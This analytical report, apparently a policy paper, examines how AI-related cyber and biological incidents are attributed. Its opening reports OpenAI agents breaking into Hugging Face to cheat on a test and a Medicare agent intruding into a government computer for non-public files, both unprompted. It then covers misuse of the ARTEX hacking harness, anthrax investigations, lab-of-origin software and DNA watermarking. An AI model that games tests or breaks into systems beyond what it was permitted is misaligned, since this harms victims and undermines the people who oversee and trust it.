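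The evidence about training is much weaker. A developer can shape a model's behavior through training as well as instructions, and OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent. A Chinese official could say that the company had built a machine that keeps attacking until it succeeds. That would be unfair, but the investigators could not have refuted it because they had not examined the training. They also could not ask the model new questions, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. This was the safe choice, but it prevented outsiders from repeating the test.

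The Medicare case would be harder to explain than the Hugging Face one. Few spies would break into a company to cheat on a test, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did. But OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent for information about medical spending, and it broke into a government computer and took non-public files on the subject, as a spy with the same assignment might have done.

Some Americans disliked OpenAI's explanation too. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called its Hugging Face announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", according to The National (2026). She objected that people were discussing "rogue" models instead of what the company had done, though she did not claim that OpenAI had ordered the attack. Beijing could quote her. The US has also told Beijing before that an attack was an accident, most famously after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade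 in 1999.

OpenAI's strongest argument would be that it had reported an intrusion the victim had not noticed, whereas an intelligence service would have kept quiet. A determined sceptic could reply that the company had admitted to a small intrusion to hide a larger one, but most people would probably find the admission reassuring, provided it came before the victim discovered the intrusion. If the Chinese engineers had found the test file in August, OpenAI's email in September would have looked like an attempt to limit the damage.

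## The ARTEX intrusions and the French refrigeration attacks of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, but in the autumn of 2026 people deliberately used AI agents to break into banks, software companies and government offices. Many of them used ARTEX, a free tool that a Chinese engineer had published that summer. In October, hackers also spoiled food in French supermarkets by tampering with the refrigerators.

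American companies and officials found different Chinese connections in the two cases. Some of the ARTEX hackers probably worked for the Chinese state. In the French case, the alleged connection was an AI model, and France blamed Iran for the attacks.

### From contest winner to FBI alert

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a network, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the work, divide it up and carry it out. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* calls ARTEX a harness, meaning software that wraps around a model and gives it tools. ARTEX contains no AI model of its own, so the user chooses one, which can be American or Chinese.

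A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub, very probably in July. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) gives that month, and the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun gives an exact date, 26 July, which Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker* repeats. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August, which may come from confusing the release with the first misuse, which the FBI dates to that month. On 3 September ARTEX won a contest organised by the Chinese technology company Baidu, ahead of about 150 other teams.

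Less than four weeks later, hackers began stealing customers' data from South Korean banks and finance companies. The authorities estimate that the hackers took details of more than 67,000 people. On 7 October the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that the attacker had used ARTEX together with Claude Code.

Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX the next day. In a statement quoted by Goh in *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*, the developer cited "the misuse of the tool" and announced that it would release no more public versions. The developer said that ARTEX was meant to help organisations test their security, opposed its illegal use, and accepted no responsibility for what lawbreakers did with it. Developers of other security tools have said much the same, and hackers have misused many of those too. But a tool that lets unskilled people run complicated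 break-ins was always likely to attract criminals.

The Wall Street Journal identified ARTEX's developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. In November ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial version, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). ThreatBook says ARTEX began as a personal project by one of its engineers. Microsoft, which has investigated several of the attacks, does not link ThreatBook to them.

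The withdrawal achieved little because other people had already copied the code. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the open internet, and many more were probably behind firewalls. On 13 November the FBI published its alert, which told organisations what to look for and how to protect themselves.

### Who blamed whom

CrowdStrike attributed the attacks on the South Korean banks, with moderate confidence, to a Chinese-speaking criminal who wanted money, not to a government. Its investigators had found a record of the attacker asking Claude to write a CV for a security researcher, using results from the attacks. The CV described the researcher as a 26-year-old man living in Maoming, Guangdong. But the CV's details contradicted one another, and CrowdStrike could not establish that they described the attacker.

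Reuters described a likely suspect as "a China-based 26-year-old". The man CrowdStrike had pointed to denied involvement and said someone had stolen his identity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*. The South Korean security firm Logpresso then reported evidence that he had belonged to a Chinese group that carries out cyberattacks for hire. He may well be guilty, but a hacker who wanted to frame him could have typed the same request to Claude.

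Microsoft made the first accusation that involved the Chinese state. On 21 October it said that a group it calls Storm-0940 had compromised ConnectWise, an American company whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. The hackers had taken over the credentials of a ConnectWise backup service and used them to try to enter the accounts of companies that used the service. Microsoft describes Storm-0940 as a "China-state aligned actor" that has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data.

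"Aligned" could describe a unit of an intelligence agency, a contractor or a group of patriotic volunteers. Microsoft gives "Storm" names to groups it is still trying to identify, and Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* notes that other companies have no known names for this one. ConnectWise accepted the attribution but said its evidence included intelligence from Microsoft, so its statement is only partly independent. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026).

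Eight days later CrowdStrike accused a different group, Vapor Panda. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how this group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telephone companies, as one would expect of a spy agency. CrowdStrike also says the group has targeted governments and think tanks since 2021, long before ARTEX existed, so the case against it probably does not rest only on its use of ARTEX.

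Amazon published its findings on 13 November, the same day as the FBI. It had watched hackers use ARTEX for about a month to steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon blamed several separate China-linked groups, with moderate confidence, and gave four reasons:

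- The hackers wrote their instructions in simplified Chinese.
- Their computers were set to China's time zone.
- The targets fitted Chinese interests.
- China-linked hackers were the main users of the tools.

The first two suggest that the hackers were Chinese, though both are easy to fake. The last is partly circular. If companies count ARTEX as a sign of Chinese hackers, they will attribute more ARTEX attacks to Chinese hackers, which will seem to confirm the link. Amazon also found that the hackers had told their agents to leave targets in mainland China alone. A state agency would do that, but so would any criminal in China who feared the local police.

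The FBI had the widest view and was the most cautious, attributing the attacks to "a variety of malicious cyber actors" and naming no government. Later in November, Microsoft's own list of ARTEX users supported this caution. It included several Chinese groups, two North Korean groups, and Storm-3358, a criminal group in Cambodia. Google had also seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August.

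| Source and date | Victims | Whom they blamed | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 7 October | South Korean banks | A Chinese-speaking criminal | Moderate |
| Microsoft, 21 October | ConnectWise and its customers | Storm-0940, "China-state aligned" | None in the news reports |
| CrowdStrike, 29 October | More than 200 organisations in 14 or more countries | Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group | None in the news reports |
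| Amazon, 13 November | Owners of AI service keys | Several China-linked groups | Moderate |
| FBI, 13 November | Organisations worldwide | Many actors, no government named | None |
| European Commission, 19 November | The Commission itself | Nobody | None |

These attributions are compatible because they concern different break-ins by different people. But someone who read only the headlines could easily conclude that one Chinese campaign was behind all the break-ins.

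### Tried, reached or entered

The figure most often cited for the ConnectWise attack is 2,250, the number of customer accounts, or "tenants", that the hackers targeted. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying "to reach" instead, as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) points out. The FBI went further, saying in its alert that the compromise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) said in its headline that the hackers had breached more than 2,250 companies, although the article reported that most attempts had failed.

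Nobody has published the true number of affected tenants. Huntress, a security firm that spotted the attack before Microsoft named a culprit, had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later it counted sign-in activity at almost 1,000 tenants and more than 300 successes. This is the best public evidence, but it is a minimum. Microsoft said a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the hackers took any data.

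The figures for Vapor Panda vary in the same way. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. The company told CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains. The larger figure, more than 15 times the smaller, includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that a break-in had succeeded. Both figures are defensible, but if a US official raised 140 victims with Beijing and a Chinese official had read the report, they could spend the meeting arguing about the number.

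### Beijing's replies

On 8 October, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to CrowdStrike's first report, saying she did not know the details of the case and that China opposed hacking. According to ABC Color's *China niega conocer ciberataque a bancos surcoreanos y pide cooperación en ciberseguridad* (2026), she added that China was even more opposed to spreading false information for political purposes. She also called for more dialogue and new international rules.

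If Mao did not know the details, she had little basis for hinting that the report was false. CrowdStrike had described a criminal who stole bank customers' data. It had not accused the Chinese government, so Beijing could have offered to help the South Korean police find him without harming itself politically. Instead, Global Times' *Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules* presented her answer as a rejection of the report.

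Mao was sharper on 4 November, after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that China would very probably use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* reported that she accused Britain of pouring the "new wine" of suppressing Chinese AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattack allegations. Her complaint that the British language was speculative is partly fair, because forecasts are speculative.

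### The European Commission says nothing

On 22 October the European Commission, the European Union's executive, found intruders in its computer systems. It did not tell the public until Politico reported the intrusion on 19 November. The attack disrupted the systems that staff use for payslips, leave and medical claims, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*.

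Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, then confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. He would not name the tool or answer a reporter who asked whether it was Chinese. "So on the attribution, I will not go there," he said, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, had detected ARTEX.

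Relying on two unnamed sources, Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind ongoing EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported on 23 November that the Commission suspected a Chinese-backed group. Albeu's *European Commission hit by month-long cyberattack amid suspicions of China-linked hackers* attributes the suspicion to the attack's sophistication and the attackers' use of a tool developed in China. Officials had also given the group the internal codename "Panda", but the name reflects their suspicion rather than adding evidence for it.

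Both reasons are weak. An attack that would have needed an expert team in 2024 may now need only one moderately competent person with ARTEX, as the FBI warned. Finding the tool is still some evidence of Chinese involvement, because Chinese state groups have used it heavily. Suppose an investigator starts with a one in four chance that a Chinese state group is responsible, and thinks such groups are three times as likely as other intruders to use ARTEX. Finding ARTEX then raises the odds from 1:3 to 3:3, or from 25 to 50 per cent. That would justify looking harder at China, but not accusing it. The ratio of three is invented, and the real one must be falling as the tool spreads to North Koreans, extortionists and others.

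The sources may also have had better evidence they did not share. Regnier told reporters that same day that there was no official attribution and that the investigation had to finish first, according to Taralej, a Bulgarian news site. The Commission's reticence drew a complaint from its main staff union, which said employees had learned about the attack from the media. But the Commission has not committed itself to an attribution it might have to defend or withdraw.

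Its caution also kept Chinese coverage calm, at least at first. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reported Regnier's remarks accurately and did not mention ARTEX or any Chinese connection.

### How investigators learn which model an attacker used

Investigators can often recognise ARTEX because its agents act very fast, try many things at once and by default do not try to hide. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed", though it warned that later ones might not. The model behind the tool is harder to identify, because the victim sees only the resulting commands.

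Anthropic knew from its own records that the GTG-1002 hackers had used Claude, but the companies investigating ARTEX mostly depended on the attackers' mistakes. In the South Korean case, the attacker left folders open on a server, and CrowdStrike found ARTEX settings and the history of Claude Code sessions in them. In the Vapor Panda case, CrowdStrike recovered transcripts showing a person giving the agents instructions in Chinese. It concluded that the agents had run mostly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but could not identify a second commercial model they had used.

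Amazon runs decoy computers around the world, some of which imitate services that give access to AI models. The hackers' agents sent these decoys requests containing the agents' own working notes, which Amazon was then able to read.

The FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, with DeepSeek's Flash models far ahead. This is useful to know, but it says little about who the attackers were, for several reasons:

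- Analysts could study only the installations they managed to find. A careful intelligence agency would be less likely to leave its settings where strangers could read them, so the figures may mostly describe careless hackers.
- The FBI's explanation for DeepSeek's popularity was that its Flash models are capable and cheap, with no obvious safeguards when the user claims to be testing security. Those advantages would appeal just as much to a hacker in Lagos or Tehran as to one in Shanghai.
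- The developer of an open-weight model cannot see who is running a downloaded copy.

Stolen keys make it even harder to identify the attacker. The hackers Amazon watched were using other people's keys to pay for their AI agents. If they ran Claude with a key stolen from a Danish hospital, Anthropic's records would correctly show that Claude had carried out the attack and that the account belonged to the hospital. An investigator who relied only on those records would identify the right model but wrongly blame the hospital.

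Park Sang-won, the head of South Korea's Financial Security Institute, similarly told Kyunghyang Shinmun that ARTEX was open source and available worldwide, so its origin did not reveal who had used it.

The model can still lead investigators to the operator if the hackers rented it from its developer. Someone who used DeepSeek through the company's own service must have opened an account or stolen someone else's, and DeepSeek might have payment details or login records. Those records would be in China, and American investigators could not get them without Chinese help. Washington could sensibly use the incident channel to ask Beijing to check who used the account on 20 October, and Beijing could do so without admitting anything.

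### Warm refrigerators in France

The best account of the French attacks in the Chinese press comes from the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. On 28 October it published an article titled "What caused supermarket fresh food to spoil overnight?" According to Global Times, the ministry said hackers had reached the refrigeration controls of hundreds of large French supermarkets over the internet and set the temperature to 50°C. The losses could run to millions of euros. The ministry advised using strong passwords and keeping industrial equipment off the public internet.

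The article was a public safety notice. According to Global Times, the ministry blamed no one, and its explanation did not involve AI. The ministry's advice suggests that the hackers may have needed only a badly protected control panel.

On 9 November, France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of the Iranian armed forces, of the attacks and warned of consequences. Three days later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, brought up the attacks at an event held by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He spoke of refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores and said, "That was a Chinese model." He also said Chinese models are dangerous because they lack guardrails. He published no evidence for either claim.

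Bessent could be right. Iranian hackers could easily get a Chinese model, and the US government might have intelligence it cannot release. The FBI's findings about DeepSeek also give his point about guardrails some support, although they concern ARTEX and not the French attacks. But he gave the public no way to check whether the hackers used AI or whether that AI was Chinese, and his claim depends on both.

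Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that Bessent later told CNBC that all AI attacks were coming from Chinese models. If that summary is accurate, he was wrong, because CrowdStrike had found Claude Code sessions on the South Korean attacker's server, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models.

Such remarks matter more coming from Bessent because he is the American chair of the AI talks with China. He spoke at the Heritage event a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

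Global Times objected the day after the Heritage event. It quoted Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, who said that investigators should examine such incidents using objective evidence and that Washington was politicising them. The article does not deny that the hackers used a Chinese model, though Freedom Bunker described Chinese state media's response as a denial. Hu complained, correctly, that Bessent had not shown that the hackers used one.

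### From "a Chinese model" to "China"

The four attribution questions have different answers in the French attacks and in two of the ARTEX cases:

| Question | South Korean banks | Vapor Panda | French refrigerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the tool? | A Chinese engineer (ARTEX) and Anthropic (Claude Code) | A Chinese engineer (ARTEX) | Not public |
| Which AI model ran it? | Claude, at least in part | Mostly DeepSeek; a second model unidentified | "A Chinese model", according to Bessent |
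| Who operated it? | Probably a Chinese-speaking criminal | A China-linked espionage group | Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to France |
| Did a state direct the operator? | Nobody has alleged it | Probably China, if CrowdStrike is right | Iran, if France is right |

The word "Chinese" would be accurate somewhere in the first two columns, and in the third if Bessent is right. It could refer to a Chinese engineer, a Chinese-speaking thief, a Chinese spy agency, or a Chinese company whose product an Iranian had downloaded. Only the spy agency's involvement would make the Chinese government responsible for the attack.

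Suppose an American official tells a reporter that Iranian hackers used a Chinese model. The reporter writes that Chinese AI spoiled food in 150 French supermarkets, and a senator asks what the president will do about Chinese attacks on France. Each person has left out a few words, and the story no longer mentions Iran.

Something similar happened in the Commission case, where people who suspected Chinese intelligence gave the tool's Chinese origin as one of their reasons. Listeners in China can make the reverse mistake. Hu treated Bessent's remark about a model as part of a campaign to suppress China's AI industry, understandably, because Bessent was condemning Chinese models in general.

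GTG-1002 used an American model in its intrusions, but the debate in Congress was about China. If the use of a Chinese model implicated Beijing in the French attacks, then GTG-1002's use of an American model would have implicated Washington. People tend to notice this problem only when their own country is blamed.

A US official could avoid most of the problem by naming the operator first and then the model, with a confidence level for each: "France blames Iran's Revolutionary Guard. We think, with low confidence, that the hackers also used a Chinese company's model." Beijing would have much less to object to in this statement than in Bessent's.

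### China's draft export ban

Beijing has begun to treat its own AI exports as a risk. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that the draft might also restrict overseas use of large language models that officials judge "world-leading".

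Chinese companies began adjusting before the ban became law. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, so outsiders cannot download and modify the full version. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing hacking material from a model's training was a good compromise but could not eliminate the risk.

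Safety may not be the only motive. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hackers in the Asia-Pacific region, thinks Beijing increasingly sees models that are good at hacking as strategic assets. A government that wanted to keep its best cyberweapons to itself would propose much the same ban as one that wanted to prevent attacks like those in France.

The ban would come too late for ARTEX, since copies are already spread worldwide. It would also be hard to enforce, because the same model can find flaws for people who want to fix them and for people who want to exploit them. Chinese officials would have to decide how capable a model must be to fall under the ban, and any American complaint about a particular model would become a complaint about their judgement.

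The ban would let Beijing answer future American complaints about dangerous Chinese models by pointing to a law against exporting them and offering to investigate. But Chinese officials can now say that a private company released a model and the government had nothing to do with it, and that answer becomes much less convincing once they decide which models may leave the country. If hackers in Tehran used an approved model to shut down an American hospital, Washington could say that the Chinese government had cleared it for export.

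## Tracing an engineered pathogen

An AI incident could also involve someone using AI to help design a dangerous virus or bacterium. If people fell ill, governments would argue about where the pathogen came from, as they did over COVID-19. Investigators would look for clues in the pattern of illness, the pathogen's genome, and the records of anyone who might have made it.

There is no public evidence that anyone has caused an outbreak with an AI-designed pathogen. We know about tracing from older cases and from experiments in which software predicts which laboratory designed a piece of DNA. Two of the best-documented cases involve anthrax.

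### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials said people had eaten contaminated meat or handled sick animals. US agencies thought that Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city, had accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. The cause mattered internationally because the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons.

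The Soviet explanation was wrong but had some basis in fact. Animals in the region had been catching anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, and livestock south of the city did die of it that April. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account to specialists in the United States. Four of the scientists who later disproved it found it plausible at the time but wanted more evidence, according to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues.

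In May 1992, a Russian newspaper quoted Russian President Boris Yeltsin as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause." Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, so the admission reflected badly on him, which makes it more believable. But he gave no details, and by September the chairman of his own committee on chemical and biological disarmament publicly doubted that the infection had come from the facility.

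The evidence that settled the matter came from a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for access since the 1980s. The team first went to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the scientists worked from what was left:

- a government list of 68 people who had died, which Russia had drawn up to compensate their families
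- interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors
- gravestones in the part of a cemetery that the city had set aside for the victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies

The autopsies showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria, which contaminated meat could not explain. The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of them were in a strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

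The team worked out the date from the city airport's weather records, which it got from an archive in Colorado. The wind blew along that line for most of Monday 2 April and rarely did again that month. Five of the patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes inside it, which began that Monday.

Meselson called the findings "definitive proof," according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. They were certainly close to proof of where the spores came from, but the team left open what the facility had been doing and why the spores escaped. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016)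 analysed the bacterium's DNA 37 years after the deaths and found no sign that anyone had engineered it.

The American accusation had therefore been right, but for 15 years nobody could demonstrate that to a neutral reader. The investigation needed a new government in Moscow and evidence that the KGB had overlooked or could not reach, such as the gravestones and the weather archive. Two of Meselson's co-authors were Russian, and one of them had treated victims in 1979, which made it harder to dismiss the findings as American propaganda.

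### The flask at Fort Detrick

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI spent 600,000 hours on the case, working in its own country with legal powers to demand samples.

Its scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, but this did little to narrow the search. The strain came from a Texas cow that died in 1981, and the US Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had since shared it with laboratories around the world. The scientists made more progress when they grew bacteria from the letters and noticed that some colonies looked unusual. They traced the differences to mutations and developed tests for four of them.

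The FBI then collected 1,070 samples of the Ames strain from American and foreign laboratories, of which 1,059 were usable. Only eight had all four mutations. The Justice Department said that every complete match came from one flask at Fort Detrick, RMR-1029, or from cultures grown from it. Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had produced the flask's spores and looked after them. He died of an overdose in July 2008, before any trial. The department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

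The FBI had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to check the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but "did not definitively demonstrate such a relationship". It gave several reasons:

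- Separate cultures can acquire the same mutations independently, and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility.
- The FBI's instructions for preparing samples were imprecise, and laboratories had shared and mixed their stocks over the years.
- The FBI could not be sure that it had found every laboratory with the strain.
- The spores in the letters could not have come straight from the flask. Someone would have had to grow new ones.

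The Justice Department had also said the sender must have had significant technical skill, but the committee found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the work required.

The committee's chair described the science in the FBI's case as "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported. A match to the flask also could not show who had taken spores from it. The committee did not conclude that the FBI had the wrong man, as it had no mandate to judge Ivins's guilt or to assess the ordinary detective work.

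According to the report, the committee learned near the end of its work that investigators had tested samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. The tests gave inconsistent evidence of DNA from the Ames strain. The committee had not seen the classified material and asked for it to be reviewed further. If China had been accused, its diplomats would probably have quoted this passage for years.

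Mayerhofer-Rochel, Plicka and colleagues (2026), in *The genome sequence of Bacillus anthracis strain "Bundesheer"*, sequenced bacteria from a postal sack at the US embassy in Vienna in 2001 and found them highly similar to the original Ames strain. Because many laboratories had received that strain, similarity alone cannot show where these bacteria came from. Keeping samples is still useful because scientists can re-examine them as methods improve.

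### Guessing the laboratory from its habits

The anthrax investigators had to rely on accidental mutations because nobody had engineered the bacteria. When someone has engineered an organism, their design choices give investigators another clue. A genetic engineer can usually achieve the same result with different components, different methods, or different DNA sequences that encode the same protein. The engineer's training, habits and resources influence these choices, which together form what *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis et al., 2020) calls a "methodological signature".

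Genetic engineering attribution uses software to recognise these signatures. Most researchers have trained and tested it on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The repository Addgene holds tens of thousands of plasmids, each labelled with the laboratory that deposited it. *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) describes a neural network trained on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. Its top prediction was correct 48 per cent of the time. Often, the distinctive feature was a combination of design choices that were individually common.

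*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) describes software that guesses which laboratory made a plasmid. The researchers used 81,834 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. They pooled laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into one category, "Unknown Engineered", which left 1,314 possible answers. They gave the software each plasmid's sequence and a few simple facts, such as its resistance to antibiotics. They tested it on plasmids it had not seen in training, and did not split families of related plasmids between the training and test data, so that it could not succeed by recognising a near copy. Its first guess was right 70 per cent of the time.

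They also checked whether the software's stated confidence was reliable, meaning that answers given with 90 per cent confidence should be right nine times in ten. After an adjustment, the stated confidence differed from the real success rate by 1.6 percentage points on average. Reliable confidence figures are useful to investigators, who have to combine the software's answer with other evidence.

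A public contest in 2020 gave teams the same data, with the names of the laboratories hidden, and offered prizes for including the right laboratory in a list of ten. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports that 75 of the 299 teams beat every earlier machine-learning system on that measure. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that did well without machine learning by comparing sequences directly.

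| Study | First guess right | Right laboratory in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Crook and colleagues (winning team) | 82% | 95% |

The software can also help clear a suspect. Crook and colleagues found that a combination of the four winning models needed a list of 177 laboratories to include the right one 99 per cent of the time, which would let investigators set aside more than 1,100 others. A government whose laboratory was not on the list would want to cite it in its defence.

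The three highest-ranked teams were accurate, but their stated probabilities were wrong by an average of 23.5 percentage points, because the contest did not penalise bad estimates. If an official read out one of those probabilities at a press conference, it would sound far more precise than it was.

*Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that ranked the right laboratory in its top ten 76 per cent of the time using only a tenth of the sequences. This should help with laboratories that have published little. The software tool Synsor addresses the earlier question of whether a piece of DNA is engineered at all.

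Interest among policy experts has grown too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) said that investigators still cannot reliably trace biological threats to their sources. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) urged the United States to invest in attribution with industry and foreign partners.

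### Why a real pathogen would be harder

Crook and colleagues called the Addgene data a "highly simplified" form of the problem. The laboratories in it submitted their designs voluntarily and under their own names, which a secret weapons programme or a company protecting its products would not do.

If the responsible laboratory is not on the list, the best result the software can give is "Unknown Engineered", and the worst is the name of an innocent laboratory with similar habits. Even on the generous assumptions that the software is right 82 per cent of the time when the responsible laboratory is listed, and that half of all responsible laboratories are listed, its first guess would be right in only 41 per cent of cases.

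The list is also skewed towards the United States, which supplied more than half of the plasmids. Alley and colleagues found that their software picked the right foreign country 76 per cent of the time overall, but accuracy varied a lot between countries and was worse for those with few deposits. Washington would have to explain to Beijing why it trusted a tool trained mostly on plasmids from American laboratories.

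An engineered virus might also contain far fewer clues about its designer than a plasmid does. A plasmid is made largely of parts that somebody chose, while the virus might be almost entirely natural, with only a few changes. Alley and colleagues said that researchers still needed to test such software on whole viral and bacterial genomes, and against people who try to disguise their work.

The researchers also tried a harder case, a plasmid they had assembled from two other laboratories' published parts. The software gave a sensibly cautious result, assigning about 35 per cent to "Unknown Engineered", 3 per cent to one of the two laboratories and 0.3 per cent to the other. When the researchers examined the plasmid in sections, the software could connect some of the parts to the laboratories that had made them. But both laboratories had only published the parts, and a careless investigator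 might have treated them as suspects. Someone could also frame a laboratory by deliberately copying its design habits.

Even a correct answer would identify only the designer. Many people can have access to a design, as they did to the Ames strain, and the DNA cannot show who released the organism or whether a government told them to.

### If AI helped with the design

Someone who asks an AI model to write DNA lets the model make many of the choices that attribution software relies on. Two strangers using the same model might produce DNA with similar signatures, and one person using two models might be mistaken for two people. This is plausible, but the studies above don't test it. An investigator might learn which model wrote the DNA but not who had used it, much as CrowdStrike could tell that a DeepSeek model had mostly run the Vapor Panda agents.

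AI could also lengthen the list of suspects. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a team at RAND has been studying how AI agents might reduce the expertise needed to make biological weapons. If less expertise is needed, investigators can rule out fewer people. It is unclear how far AI has reduced it so far. War on the Rocks, a US website on defence and foreign policy, cites a March 2025 National Academies report which concluded that AI systems did not understand biology well enough to design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. That report is now a year and a half old, and the field changes quickly.

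One response is to watermark AI-written DNA, as some companies do with text. Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, adapted SynthID, a method that Google DeepMind developed for text, to two models that write DNA six letters at a time. It works as follows:

1. At each step, a secret key and the preceding 24 letters assign a set of ones and zeros to every possible next group of six letters.
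2. The model slightly favours groups with more ones.
3. Someone with the key can later recompute the ones and zeros. In ordinary DNA about half should be ones, and a clear excess reveals the watermark.

The person checking does not know where the AI-written part starts, which of DNA's two strands it is on, or how the model divided the letters into groups. The software therefore tries every possibility, more than 16,000 for a sequence of about 3,500 letters. It requires much stronger evidence as a result, because so many tries make a false positive more likely.

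The detector found all 3,088 watermarked sequences from each model, even after the researchers changed, added or removed one letter. It wrongly flagged between one and two in every thousand ordinary sequences. It still found almost all the watermarked sequences when the researchers randomly edited 2 per cent of positions, but missed most of them at 10 per cent.

These results are very good for a first test, but there are some large gaps. The researchers did not test whether someone who understood the detector could remove the mark, or whether the marked DNA would work in a living cell. The two models share much of their training data, so they are not really independent tests. An error rate of one false alarm per thousand is fine for checking one suspicious sequence but too high for searching a database, since a million natural sequences would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

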